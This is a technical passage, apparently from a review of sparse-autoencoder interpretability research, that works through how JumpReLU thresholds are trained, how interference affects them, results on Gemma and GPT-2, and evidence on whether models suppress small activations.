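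This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a probability density by counting the samples near a point. Let $\lambda=1.2$, $\theta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and suppose that 8 of the 4,096 readings in a batch are between 0.95 and 1.05. The estimated density is $8/(4{,}096\times0.1)$, or about 0.02. If the latent's feature appears alone on these inputs, $I$ is about 2 for readings just below the threshold, because the latent is off and the whole feature is missing from the reconstruction, and 0 for readings just above it. With four readings on each side, the average of $I$ is 1, so the gradient is $(1-1.2)\times0.02$, or −0.004, and training raises the threshold.

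A narrow window gives noisy estimates because it contains few readings, while a wide one biases the estimates by including readings too far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=0.001$, with the activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. Smoother windows, which give more weight to readings near the centre, worked about as well as the rectangular one.

### The price of one active latent

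The example suggests where the threshold stops. Take a feature that no other feature interferes with, and a latent that has exactly its direction, with length one. At the threshold the feature's intensity is $\theta$, and switching the latent off adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error. The gradient becomes

$$(\theta^2-\lambda)\,p(\theta).$$

It is negative for $\theta$ below $\sqrt\lambda$ and positive above, so training moves the threshold towards

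$$\theta=\sqrt{\lambda}$$

from either side. We can check this without calculus. Keeping an instance of intensity $g$ costs $\lambda$, and dropping it costs $g^2$, so keeping it is cheaper only if $g$ is above $\sqrt\lambda$. In the example with $\lambda=1.2$, the threshold would settle at about 1.10.

The threshold therefore depends on the penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, regardless of whether the feature is present. With $\lambda=1$, a feature at intensity 0.8 gives zero output, even though only that feature could have produced the reading in this noise-free setting, because activating the latent would remove only 0.64 of squared error and add a penalty of 1. Raising $\lambda$ to get a sparser SAE raises the threshold without any new evidence about the feature. Doubling all the activations while leaving $\lambda$ alone also changes the result, because the threshold stays at $\sqrt\lambda$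 and the 0.8 becomes 1.6, which passes.

The feature's frequency makes no difference either, because the density $p(\theta)$ multiplies both sides of the trade-off, except where the density is zero. If a feature has an intensity of about 5 whenever it appears, no readings fall between 0 and 5, and any threshold in that gap gives the same outputs and the same loss. A learned threshold can therefore stop at an arbitrary value in the gap without doing harm.

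The result also casts doubt on JumpReLU's main attraction over BatchTopK, its separate threshold for each latent. Without interference, every latent whose readings are spread continuously ends up with the same threshold, $\sqrt\lambda$, so a single shared threshold would work just as well. Separate thresholds become useful when readings are noisy, because the average benefit at the threshold then differs between latents.

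### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs disturbed the language model's predictions less than the gated SAEs did. They matched the TopK SAEs and were often slightly better. JumpReLU SAEs also took less computation to train, because they need neither the gated SAE's auxiliary pass nor TopK's sorting.

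Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this "a mild improvement", which seems fair for results from one language model. The results are also indirect evidence about magnitudes, since reconstruction depends on the directions and on which latents are active as well. The warning in *Sparse but Wrong* about comparing reconstructions at a fixed L0 applies here too.

To check interpretability, five people judged whether each of 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs, had mostly one meaning, answering yes, maybe or no. The three designs got similar ratings. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's outputs on a scale from 0 to 10. The predictions correlated slightly better with the true outputs for JumpReLU latents than for gated ones, but the scores varied widely within each design. Unlike most interpretability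 scores, this test uses magnitudes, but a correlation is evidence about ordering and would not detect an error of scale.

The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than the gated SAEs did, a problem Anthropic had also had with its tanh penalty. But the gated SAEs had about as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as the JumpReLU ones, and considerably more at higher L0. The latents active on over 10% of tokens were less interpretable, although this improved in sparser SAEs. They never exceeded 0.06% of an SAE's latents, or about 79 out of 131,000, but 79 such latents would still supply about eight or more of the active latents on an average token.

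The human ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem. Only 135 of the rated latents came from JumpReLU SAEs, and fewer than 0.06% of latents were very frequent, so the chance that the sample included even one was under 10%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later argued more generally, in an update on Google DeepMind's research, that the average interpretability of randomly sampled latents can mislead, because a few latents that are always active and hard to interpret barely lower it.

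Researchers still disagree about whether frequently active latents are a defect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, argues that they are not. A reader's comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* raises a similar objection to suppressing them. Some properties may be present on most tokens and need several dimensions to represent, so their latents would be active often and look uninterpretable. Splitting these latents into rarer ones could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from what the model represents.

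### Later training recipes

Anthropic adopted JumpReLU in its January 2025 *Circuits Updates* but changed the loss. Its sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big),$$

with $c=4$ and $\lambda_S$ rising steadily from zero to about 20 over the whole of training. This penalty depends on the latents' outputs, so its gradient reaches the encoder and decoder weights as well as the thresholds.

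Another term in Anthropic's loss prevents dead latents. It adds $\lambda_P\,\theta_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ for every latent that is inactive on an input, with $\lambda_P$ set to $3\times10^{-6}$. The threshold's main gradient vanishes when no readings fall near it, which would leave a latent with a very high threshold permanently inactive. The extra term keeps lowering the threshold until some readings exceed it. The term is too small to have much effect on a latent that is already regularly active.

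Anthropic published no benchmarks with its recipe. A researcher who worked on *Sparse but Wrong* tried it and recommends it in *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. In that researcher's experience, the original JumpReLU recipe needed about 2 billion tokens, L0 hardly fell during the first billion, and training never worked on a toy model. Anthropic's version trained about as easily as an L1 SAE. On a toy model it tended to settle near the true L0, though less reliably than L1 did. On Gemma-2-2b it outperformed BatchTopK at classifying text from 16 latents when L0 was high, possibly because each latent could keep its own threshold.

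The width of the window may be part of the explanation. Anthropic uses $\varepsilon=2$ and scales the activations to an average length of $\sqrt n$, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The window is then about 3% of the average length, compared with 0.1% in the original recipe, so many more readings contribute to each update of a threshold. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the window's width separately from Anthropic's other changes.

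Google DeepMind kept a penalty on the count but aimed it at a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2$$

in 2024. The trained SAEs came close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

With the squared penalty, the effect of activating one more latent depends on how many are already active. With $\lambda=1$ and a target of 50, one more active latent raises the penalty by about 0.008 on an input that already has 60, and lowers it by about 0.008 on an input with only 40. Because a latent's threshold is the same on every input, training can only adjust it to the average change in penalty across inputs where the latent's value is near the threshold. A feature that usually appears among many others should therefore get a higher threshold than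 one that appears in simpler inputs, even without interference.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this penalty for a large open release of SAEs, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December. The release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with L0 targets between 10 and 150. All of its SAEs use JumpReLU, but the researcher who recommended Anthropic's recipe says most practitioners train BatchTopK SAEs because they are easier.

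McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that are active too often. It uses the same windowed derivative, because a latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch. An aggressive setting removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. If a feature is present on 30% of tokens, any single latent in such an SAE must be inactive on at least two thirds of those tokens.

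### Bias from the newer penalties

The ordinary L0 penalty, the squared version and the frequency penalty depend only on which latents are active, so they don't shrink the magnitude of a latent that stays above its threshold. They can still remove a feature's weaker instances by raising the threshold.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with a squared L0 penalty on medical text, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. They compared these with Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope SAEs, which also use JumpReLU but were trained on general text. The reconstruction bias γ was close to 1 for all of the SAEs, which rules out general shrinkage but not errors in individual latents.

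Anthropic's tanh penalty does depend on magnitude, so it could bring shrinkage back. The rule from the section on L1 penalties gives the size of the effect. For a decoder direction of length one, the shortfall is half of $\lambda_S$ times the penalty's slope:

$$\frac{\lambda_S}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{\cosh^2(c\,a)}$$

With $\lambda_S=20$ and $c=4$, a latent with magnitude 1.1 falls short by about 0.02. At that magnitude the tanh is almost flat, so the penalty is practically a fixed 20 per active latent. A lone feature would need an intensity of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, before activating its latent reduced the total loss, and at 4.5 the shortfall is far too small to measure. With $c=0.1$ instead, a latent with magnitude 4.5 would fall short by about 0.8.

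According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also use a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input without the latents outside the group. This loss could distort magnitudes too, although it isn't a sparsity penalty. In the earlier TopK example, C's best magnitude rose from 3 to 3.6 when D, whose direction had a cosine of 0.3 with C's, did not contribute to the reconstruction. The same would happen in the smallest group's reconstruction if C were in that group and D outside it. If the loss weights the reconstructions with and without D equally, the best compromise for C is about 3.3, which is 10% too high.

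## Where a threshold should sit relative to interference

Without interference, a JumpReLU latent's threshold settles at $\sqrt\lambda$ for every feature. When there is interference, a good threshold would be above most of it and below most of the genuine readings, but the two can overlap so much that no threshold separates them well.

### How large interference gets

Suppose that feature directions are random vectors of length one in $n$ dimensions. The dot product of two such directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. If $s$ features are active with intensity 1, the reading along an absent feature's direction is the sum of $s$ of these dot products. Positive and negative ones partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of $s$:

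$$\sigma=\sqrt{s/n}$$

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. With 50 active features, $\sigma$ is about 0.15, which is small next to an intensity of 1. But there are so many absent features that some will have much larger readings by chance. If the model represents 16,384 features, 16,334 are absent, and about 22 of those have readings more than three standard deviations above zero. The largest reading is typically around 0.6, and its average is at most 0.65 by the standard bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of absent features.

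With a threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, between five and six absent features would falsely activate on a typical input, and almost no present ones would be missed. Raising the threshold to 0.63 would reduce false activations to about 0.2 per input and increase misses to about 0.3, which is close to the lowest total number of errors. The best threshold is above the halfway point because absent features outnumber present ones by more than 300 to one. A feature with an intensity of 0.3 would exceed the 0.63 threshold about 1% of the time.

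If the active features have unequal intensities, $\sigma$ is roughly the length of the activation vector divided by $\sqrt n$, so longer vectors produce more interference. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses SAEs to study models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, has a formula for the effect on a fixed threshold. If a reading $z$ is normally distributed around zero with variance $v$, then

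$$\Pr(|z|>\tau)=2\,\Phi(-\tau/\sqrt v),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability rises with the variance even if no direction moves. In the Gemma-sized example, increasing the standard deviation of the interference by a quarter would raise the number of absent features above the old three-deviation line from 22 to about 134. A threshold that works on one kind of text may be too low on another.

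Real feature directions aren't random. A model could reduce interference by learning perpendicular directions for features that often appear together. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, makes its planted directions less random by starting with random vectors and pushing them towards being perpendicular for 100 steps.

Interference can also be much larger than the random estimate, because related features may have similar directions and appear together. Their contributions then add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the 50 active features have an average cosine of 0.01 with an absent feature's direction. That is half the size of a typical random cosine in 2,304 dimensions, but it shifts the reading by 0.5, or more than three standard deviations. An encoder bias can cancel a constant shift, but not one that changes with the topic of the text.

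*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in some models, where a few dimensions have average values that are large compared with how much they vary from token to token. At the start of training, these dimensions raise or lower each latent's pre-activation according to how well its direction lines up with the average activation vector. Simon and colleagues conclude that this kills latents. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but over 70% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules.

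### False positives or distorted magnitudes

The gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues has a toy example with more interference. When the feature is absent, the reading along its direction is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The feature is present half the time.

Given a reading $z$, a ReLU latent outputs zero if $z$ is below some value $t$ and $m(z-t)$ if it is above, where $m$ is an adjustable gain. So $t$ is both the activation threshold and the point from which the latent measures magnitude. A JumpReLU latent can use different values for these two roles.

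| Latent | Active when feature is absent | Inactive when feature is present | Output at readings of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $t=0$, $m=1$ | 50% | almost never | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
| ReLU, $t=1$, $m=2$ | 16% | 2% | 1, 2, 3 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 16% | 2% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |

With $t=0$, the ReLU measures the feature correctly but activates on half of the inputs without it. With $t=1$, it avoids most of these false positives, but it exaggerates the differences between readings even when its output is doubled. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that a gain of 2 probably isn't optimal. A gain of about 1.8 minimizes the squared error, but it gives outputs of 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, so a ratio of 5 to 3 still becomes 3 to 1.

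The JumpReLU corrects the magnitudes, but it has exactly as many false positives as a ReLU with the same threshold. Its false positives are larger, because a reading of 1.1 caused by interference passes through as 1.1, while the ReLU turns it into 0.2. The average false positive is about 1.5 with the JumpReLU and 1.05 with the ReLU.

### Rare features need stronger evidence

When the feature is present half the time, a reading of about 1.17 is as likely to come from an input with the feature as from one without it, so a threshold near that value makes the fewest mistakes. But features are usually much rarer, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge.

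To see what changes, let $p$ be the fraction of inputs with the feature. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the feature is present, given a reading $z$, are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot 2\exp\!\Big(\frac{z^2}{2}-2(z-2)^2\Big).$$

The second factor, how much more likely the reading is with the feature than without it, peaks at about 29 when $z=8/3$. If $p$ is 1%, the odds before seeing the reading are 1 to 99, and even that reading raises them only to 29 to 99, a probability of about 23%. With $p$ at 1%, then, no reading makes the feature more likely present than absent, so a latent makes the fewest detection errors by never activating.

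This result is partly due to an oddity in the example. Readings vary less when the feature is present than when it is absent, although other features should interfere just as much in both cases. If we give both distributions a standard deviation of 1, higher readings always make the feature more likely, and at $p=1\%$ its presence and absence are equally likely at a reading of about 3.3. A threshold there would still miss about 90% of the feature's appearances, and a third of the activations above it would be false.

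In this example, the present and absent cases are only two standard deviations apart, compared with nearly seven in the random estimate for Gemma 2 2B. The example is therefore pessimistic if directions are close to random and features appear at full intensity, but it is more realistic for weak instances and for features with many similar neighbours.

### The threshold that reconstruction favours

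We can also use the gradient that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived for JumpReLU thresholds to find where a threshold settles when readings are noisy. The derivation below is not in their paper. It assumes that the latent has exactly its feature's direction, with length one, and that the other latents perfectly reconstruct everything else in the input.

Suppose the latent's reading is exactly at the threshold $\theta$ and the feature's true intensity is $g$. Leaving the latent off adds $g^2$ to the squared error. Switching it on adds $(g-\theta)^2$ and a penalty of $\lambda$. Switching it on therefore reduces the error by

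$$g^2-(g-\theta)^2=2\theta g-\theta^2.$$

The true intensity can differ between inputs that give the same reading, so let $m(\theta)$ be its average over the inputs with a reading of $\theta$. The threshold settles where the average reduction in error equals the penalty:

$$2\theta\,m(\theta)-\theta^2=\lambda$$

Without interference, $m(\theta)=\theta$ and the condition becomes $\theta^2=\lambda$, as before. With interference, $m(\theta)$ is usually lower than $\theta$ for a rare feature, because many of the inputs with a reading of $\theta$ don't contain the feature. If $m(\theta)$ is less than half of $\theta$, activating the latent increases the reconstruction error, so the threshold must be higher than $\theta$ even when $\lambda$ is zero.

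The next table compares this threshold with the one that minimizes detection errors. The feature has an intensity of 2 whenever it is present, and the interference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Feature present on | Fewest detection errors | Reconstruction, $\lambda=0$ | Reconstruction, $\lambda=1$ | Reconstruction, $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
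| 1% of inputs | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.81 |

At each $\lambda$, the rarer feature gets the higher threshold, so a single shared threshold would be too high for the common feature or too low for the rare one.

The detection threshold doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the SAE's threshold matches it only by coincidence, as it nearly does here at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=3$, the latent for the rare feature misses 35% of the feature's appearances, compared with 20% at the detection threshold. The difference can be much larger for a feature with varying intensity. As in the noise-free case, an SAE with $\lambda=1$ drops a reading of 0.8. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.15, that reading is over five standard deviations above zero and almost certainly genuine unless the feature is extremely rare.

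The best threshold for detection also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which the SAE's loss does not take into account. If a miss is nine times as bad, it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the probability that the feature is present is above 10%. For the rare feature in the table, this lowers the threshold from 1.57 to 1.30. Misses fall from 20% to 8%, while the share of alarms that are false rises from 9% to 33%.

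Under this condition, a JumpReLU's outputs just above the threshold can be systematically too high, even though no penalty acts on them. This happens because the JumpReLU outputs the reading itself rather than the average true intensity at that reading. For the rare feature with $\lambda=1$, a reading just above the threshold gives an output of 1.60, but the average true intensity at that reading is only 1.11, because the feature is absent in nearly half of these cases.

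This result depends heavily on what the other latents reconstruct. If none of them reconstructs the features causing the interference, the projection of those features onto this latent's direction is a part of the input that only this latent can supply. Including it reduces the error whether or not the latent's own feature is present. The condition goes back to $\theta^2=\lambda$, and the threshold no longer depends on whether the reading comes from the latent's own feature or from interference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues have this case in mind when they say that activating on interference can be good for reconstruction and bad only for sparsity. Trained SAEs reconstruct some but not all of the other features, so their thresholds probably fall between the two cases.

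### Whether the readings form two peaks

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduce the JumpReLU with a diagram in which pre-activations are high when a feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Both this diagram and the example in the gated SAE paper are toy models. If a real latent's pre-activations formed two separate peaks like those in the diagram, the gap between them would be the natural place for a threshold, but there may be no visible gap.

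A second peak can be hard to see even when it exists. In the Gemma-sized example, each feature is present on about 0.3% of inputs. Its readings would form a distinct peak at 1, but one more than 300 times lower than the peak at zero, so it would be visible only on a logarithmic scale. If the feature's intensity varied continuously between 0 and 1, its readings would fill the gap and there might be no second peak. A histogram of a latent's outputs doesn't show the readings below the threshold, because the encoder has already set them to zero.

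Two peaks also don't guarantee that the upper one is the feature and the lower one is noise. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with a second feature, the latent's reading is 1 whenever that feature appears alone at an intensity of 5. These readings would form their own peak, caused by an error in the latent's direction.

There is little quantitative work on these distributions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, say that nobody had previously measured how the activation distributions for different concepts differ between SAEs and the models they are trained on.

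### Interpretability at low and high activation

A more common approach is to check whether a latent means the same thing when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with a latent for Arabic script, which is easy to check because Arabic characters have their own Unicode blocks. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its output was above 5.

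Three quarters of the barely active cases were false positives, but a token on which the latent was barely active was still nearly 200 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token. These activations are therefore evidence when compared with the base rate, even though we would call them noise if we required certainty.

The false positives contribute little to the latent's total output. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by the latent's activation, most of the total came from Arabic text. Raising the threshold would therefore improve precision considerably while removing only a small part of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. It would also exclude the Arabic tokens that activate the latent weakly.

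Other latents followed a similar pattern. Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's range into 11 equal intervals, from zero to its maximum, and one of them rated examples from each interval without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Examples from the higher intervals fitted the latent's interpretation better than those from the lower ones. They suggest this may be because the latent's direction is at a slight angle to the correct one. No threshold would correct that angle, although a higher threshold would hide some of the poorly fitting examples.

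Some apparent false positives are labeling errors. Another of the latents responds to DNA sequences, and Bricken and colleagues checked it with a rule that accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In their sample from several activation levels, the latent was right in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the rule. For instance, the rule rejected DNA sequences containing spaces. Precision measured at low activation is only as reliable as the labels, which are probably least accurate for borderline cases.

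Studies that sample a latent's whole activation range don't always report results for each part of it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested latents from a model that predicts molecular structures. In each trial, a judge had to pick the one example of five that didn't belong with the rest, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The study divided each latent's activation range into ten equal bands and ran six trials for each band that contained examples. But it reported one average score per latent, and counted a latent as interpretable if that average reached 50%. The median latent had 42 trials, enough for seven bands. A latent with perfect scores in three bands and chance scores in the other four would average 54% and pass, even though its weaker activations might mean nothing.

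### Setting thresholds after training

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) calculated the shared threshold of a BatchTopK SAE in the usual way, but from batches held out of training. The threshold varied very little across training runs, from 0.783 to 0.787 for one model and from 0.741 to 0.743 for the other.

The same SAEs show why a learned threshold has to be judged against the readings of its own latent, and not directly against the random estimate. They rescale every activation vector to a length of $\sqrt n$, so a random direction of length one would give readings with a standard deviation of about 1, and more than a fifth of them would exceed 0.785. A sparse SAE activates far fewer than a fifth of its latents, so its encoder must be keeping most readings low in other ways, such as negative biases, small weights or directions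 that avoid common sources of interference.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each latent of a BatchTopK SAE. Using 5 million tokens, it finds the value at which the latent would be active as often as it is under BatchTopK. If the two rates match exactly, the threshold adds as many active tokens as it drops, so the method is called an equal-error-rate criterion. "Error" here means disagreement with BatchTopK, not with whether the feature is present. If a feature is present on 5% of tokens and BatchTopK activates its latent on 2%, the calibrated threshold will also activate it on 2%. The method suits its purpose, which was to count in a reproducible way which latents are active together.

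Thresholds can also help distinguish kinds of inactivity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats an inactive latent as "not emitted" if its encoder direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation vector, and as suppressed if its pre-activation is clearly negative. For JumpReLU SAEs, the learned threshold gives a scale for deciding what counts as near zero. Other SAEs have no such scale, so the paper uses an angular tolerance of 0.1, which it justifies with a geometric argument but describes as pragmatic. In 2,304 dimensions, this is nearly five times the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions. A feature that is present but weak can fall within this tolerance. For example, in an input with 50 other perpendicular features at intensity 1, a feature at 0.6 has a cosine of only 0.08 with the activation vector.

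None of these methods calibrates a threshold against the presence of the feature, because that would require labels. Where labels exist, as they do for Arabic script, one could simply choose the lowest threshold that gives an acceptable share of correct activations. Synthetic data provides labels for every feature, but *SynthSAEBench* doesn't use them to adjust thresholds. It scores each latent as a detector of its best-matching planted feature and counts any output above zero as a detection. A latent therefore gets a low score if either its direction is bad or its threshold is badly placed.

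### Interference or weak evidence

Weak activations may be interference, meaning that the feature is absent and the latent is responding to other features with overlapping directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that ReLU SAEs are particularly prone to this. The L1 penalty is small when a latent activates weakly by mistake, and a threshold high enough to prevent these activations would distort the strong ones. They hoped that gated SAEs would have less of this noise.

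A weak activation may instead mean that the model itself has only weak evidence for the feature. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes some neurons as adding up pieces of evidence for a feature and activating once the total passes a threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that most features, like the bridge mentioned earlier, are yes-or-no properties whose intensity reflects the model's confidence. A basketball feature might then have a truly low intensity in a text that mentions a court and a score but not the sport.

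In the two-Gaussian example, a reading of 1 means different things under these interpretations. Under the interference interpretation, the true intensity is either 0 or about 2, and an observer doesn't know which. If the feature is present half the time, there is about a 31% chance that it is present at that reading. Under the evidence interpretation, the true intensity may be 1, because the model's own evidence is weak. An encoder that cuts the reading to zero corrects an error under the interference interpretation but introduces one if the true intensity is 1.

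Both readings predict that weak activations will often be incorrect, so the share of correct activations at each level can't be used to decide between them. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Hebrew script that is also weakly active on other languages with non-Latin scripts. This could be interference, if the model gives related scripts similar directions, or weak evidence for Hebrew, since a fragment of an unfamiliar script makes Hebrew more likely than English text does. A test could hold the context fixed and remove the other active features from the activation vector one at a time. Interference should disappear along with the features that cause it, while the model's own weak representation of Hebrew should remain. That representation would affect the model's behaviour only if later layers respond to it.

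## Whether activity below the threshold matters to the model

When an SAE sets a small projection to zero, that projection is still present in the language model's activation vector. Two hypotheses differ on whether later layers use it. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model also treats small projections as zero, so an SAE that discards them matches the model's behavior. Under the joint-information hypothesis, many small projections together carry information that later layers use, and the SAE discards that information.

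Weak activations could matter jointly. If 400 perpendicular features are each present at an intensity of 0.1 and an SAE has a threshold of 0.5, every latent outputs zero. But the features' combined contribution has a squared length of $400\times0.1^2=4$, the same as a single feature at intensity 2. A neuron in the next layer with a weight of 0.05 on each of the 400 directions would receive an input of $400\times0.1\times0.05=2$ from them. The SAE could learn one latent for their sum if the 400 intensities always rose and fell together, but no small set of latents can represent them if they vary separately.

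*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which activations on reasoning text have the form $a\mathbf{v}_1+b\mathbf{g}$. Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is a direction they all share, and $\mathbf{g}$ spreads random variation evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Each coordinate of the variation is typically about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in size. With $a=1$, $b=2$ and $k=401$, this is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the shared direction and deletes practically all of the variation, even though the variation is about twice as long as the shared part. This shows how an SAE could lose the information, but not that any language model stores or uses information this way.

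### Why a model would suppress small readings

The suppression hypothesis comes from theories of computation in superposition, which describe how a network could compute new features from ones that interfere with each other. If each layer passed its interference on to the next, the errors would build up. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, argue that these networks therefore need some form of error correction.

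A ReLU neuron with a negative bias can filter out most readings that contain only interference. In the Gemma-sized example from the previous section, interference had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If a later layer added up 100 readings with independent interference, the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of about 1.5, more than a whole feature's intensity of 1. If each reading first goes through a neuron with a bias of −0.5, the neuron sets more than 99.9% of the interference-only readings to zero, while a reading of 1 still gives an output of 0.5.

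Even if a model suppresses weak readings, an SAE's threshold may differ from the model's cutoff, because training sets the threshold without reference to that cutoff. If the model suppresses readings below 0.4 and the SAE zeroes those below 1, a reading of 0.8 is missing from the SAE's output but still affects the model.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel tested for error correction in GPT-2-small. They ran 10-token passages of web text through the model and perturbed the residual stream at the last token, before the second layer. In one version, they rotated the residual stream vector towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. They measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more.

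Rotating a real activation barely changed the model's output until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When the rotation started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

A 40° rotation is large, keeping 77% of the original vector and adding a perpendicular component 64% as long as the original. But this component points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, so it spreads over many features and typically changes the reading along any one of them by only about 2.3% of the vector's length. By comparison, if 100 perpendicular features of equal intensity made up the activation, each would have a reading of 10% of the length. The plateau is therefore what we would expect if the model suppressed small readings. However, the rotation also lowers every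 active feature's intensity by 23%, and suppressing small readings doesn't explain why this has so little effect on the output.

Heimersheim warns that the comparison may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely when given vectors unlike its usual activations.

Another of the experiments seemed to connect the plateaus to features. Rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it towards a random vector. This would make sense if two real activations differ in a few hundred features, because the perturbation would be more concentrated and would push some readings past the model's cutoff earlier. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this experiment. The direction from one activation to another includes the negative of the starting activation, so moving along it also removes what was already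 there. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction instead, real activations had almost the same effect as random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the rotation result.

There is better evidence for the plateaus themselves. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) found that they emerge during training and become sharper with further training and in larger models, so they aren't simply a consequence of the architecture.

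*Activation Plateaus* (2025) looked in GPT-2 Large for the source of plateaus, which are ranges over which changing an activation barely changes the output. It gradually moved the activation for the last word of "The house was big" towards the one for the last word of "The house was in". For some such pairs, the output stayed close to the first sentence's for much of the way and then switched abruptly. The plateaus got flatter with each additional layer. They disappeared when the experiment held the outputs of the MLP blocks, which contain the model's neurons, at their average over the path. Holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect, and a version of the model without LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations, gave almost identical curves.

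A theory that neurons suppress noise would predict the effect there. But for other pairs of sentences, the output changed at a fairly constant rate throughout, so small changes do sometimes affect it. Moving between two sentences also changes many features at once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether each feature has its own cutoff.

### Whether the model has cutoffs for particular features

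If each feature had its own cutoff, any sparse combination of features should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) by adding SAE latents together to build artificial activations, then perturbing them. The plateaus were much less pronounced than those around real activations. Imitating the sparsity of real combinations and the similarity between their latents' directions made the plateaus more pronounced, but only about as flat as those around random vectors. SAE reconstruction error explained very little of the difference. So either the latents are not the model's features, or the model's tolerance of noise depends on which features occur together.

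*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* provides more direct evidence from six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It estimates the direction of a feature, such as language, sentiment or verb tense, by subtracting the average activation for one kind of text from the average for another. Perturbing an early layer along one of these directions changed later activations more than perturbing it along a mixture of them.

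A cutoff would produce this result. Suppose two perpendicular features each have a cutoff of 0.8. A perturbation of length 1 along one of them exceeds the cutoff, but a perturbation of the same length split equally between them gives a reading of 0.71 on each and has no effect. If each reading's effect were proportional to its square and the effects added up, both perturbations would have the same total effect. The result therefore requires a response steeper than quadratic, but not necessarily a sharp threshold.

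An earlier post on the same kind of experiment, *Finding features in transformers* (2026), also tested SAE latents. Moving activations from English towards Mandarin, or from Python towards Haskell, produced a much stronger response than moving them along latents' directions. Like random directions, the latents' directions needed much larger perturbations. This casts some doubt on the idea that an SAE's threshold copies the model's. The model may suppress small readings along its own features' directions, but if the latents point elsewhere, zeroing their weak readings doesn't reproduce that suppression.

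### What SAEs fail to reconstruct

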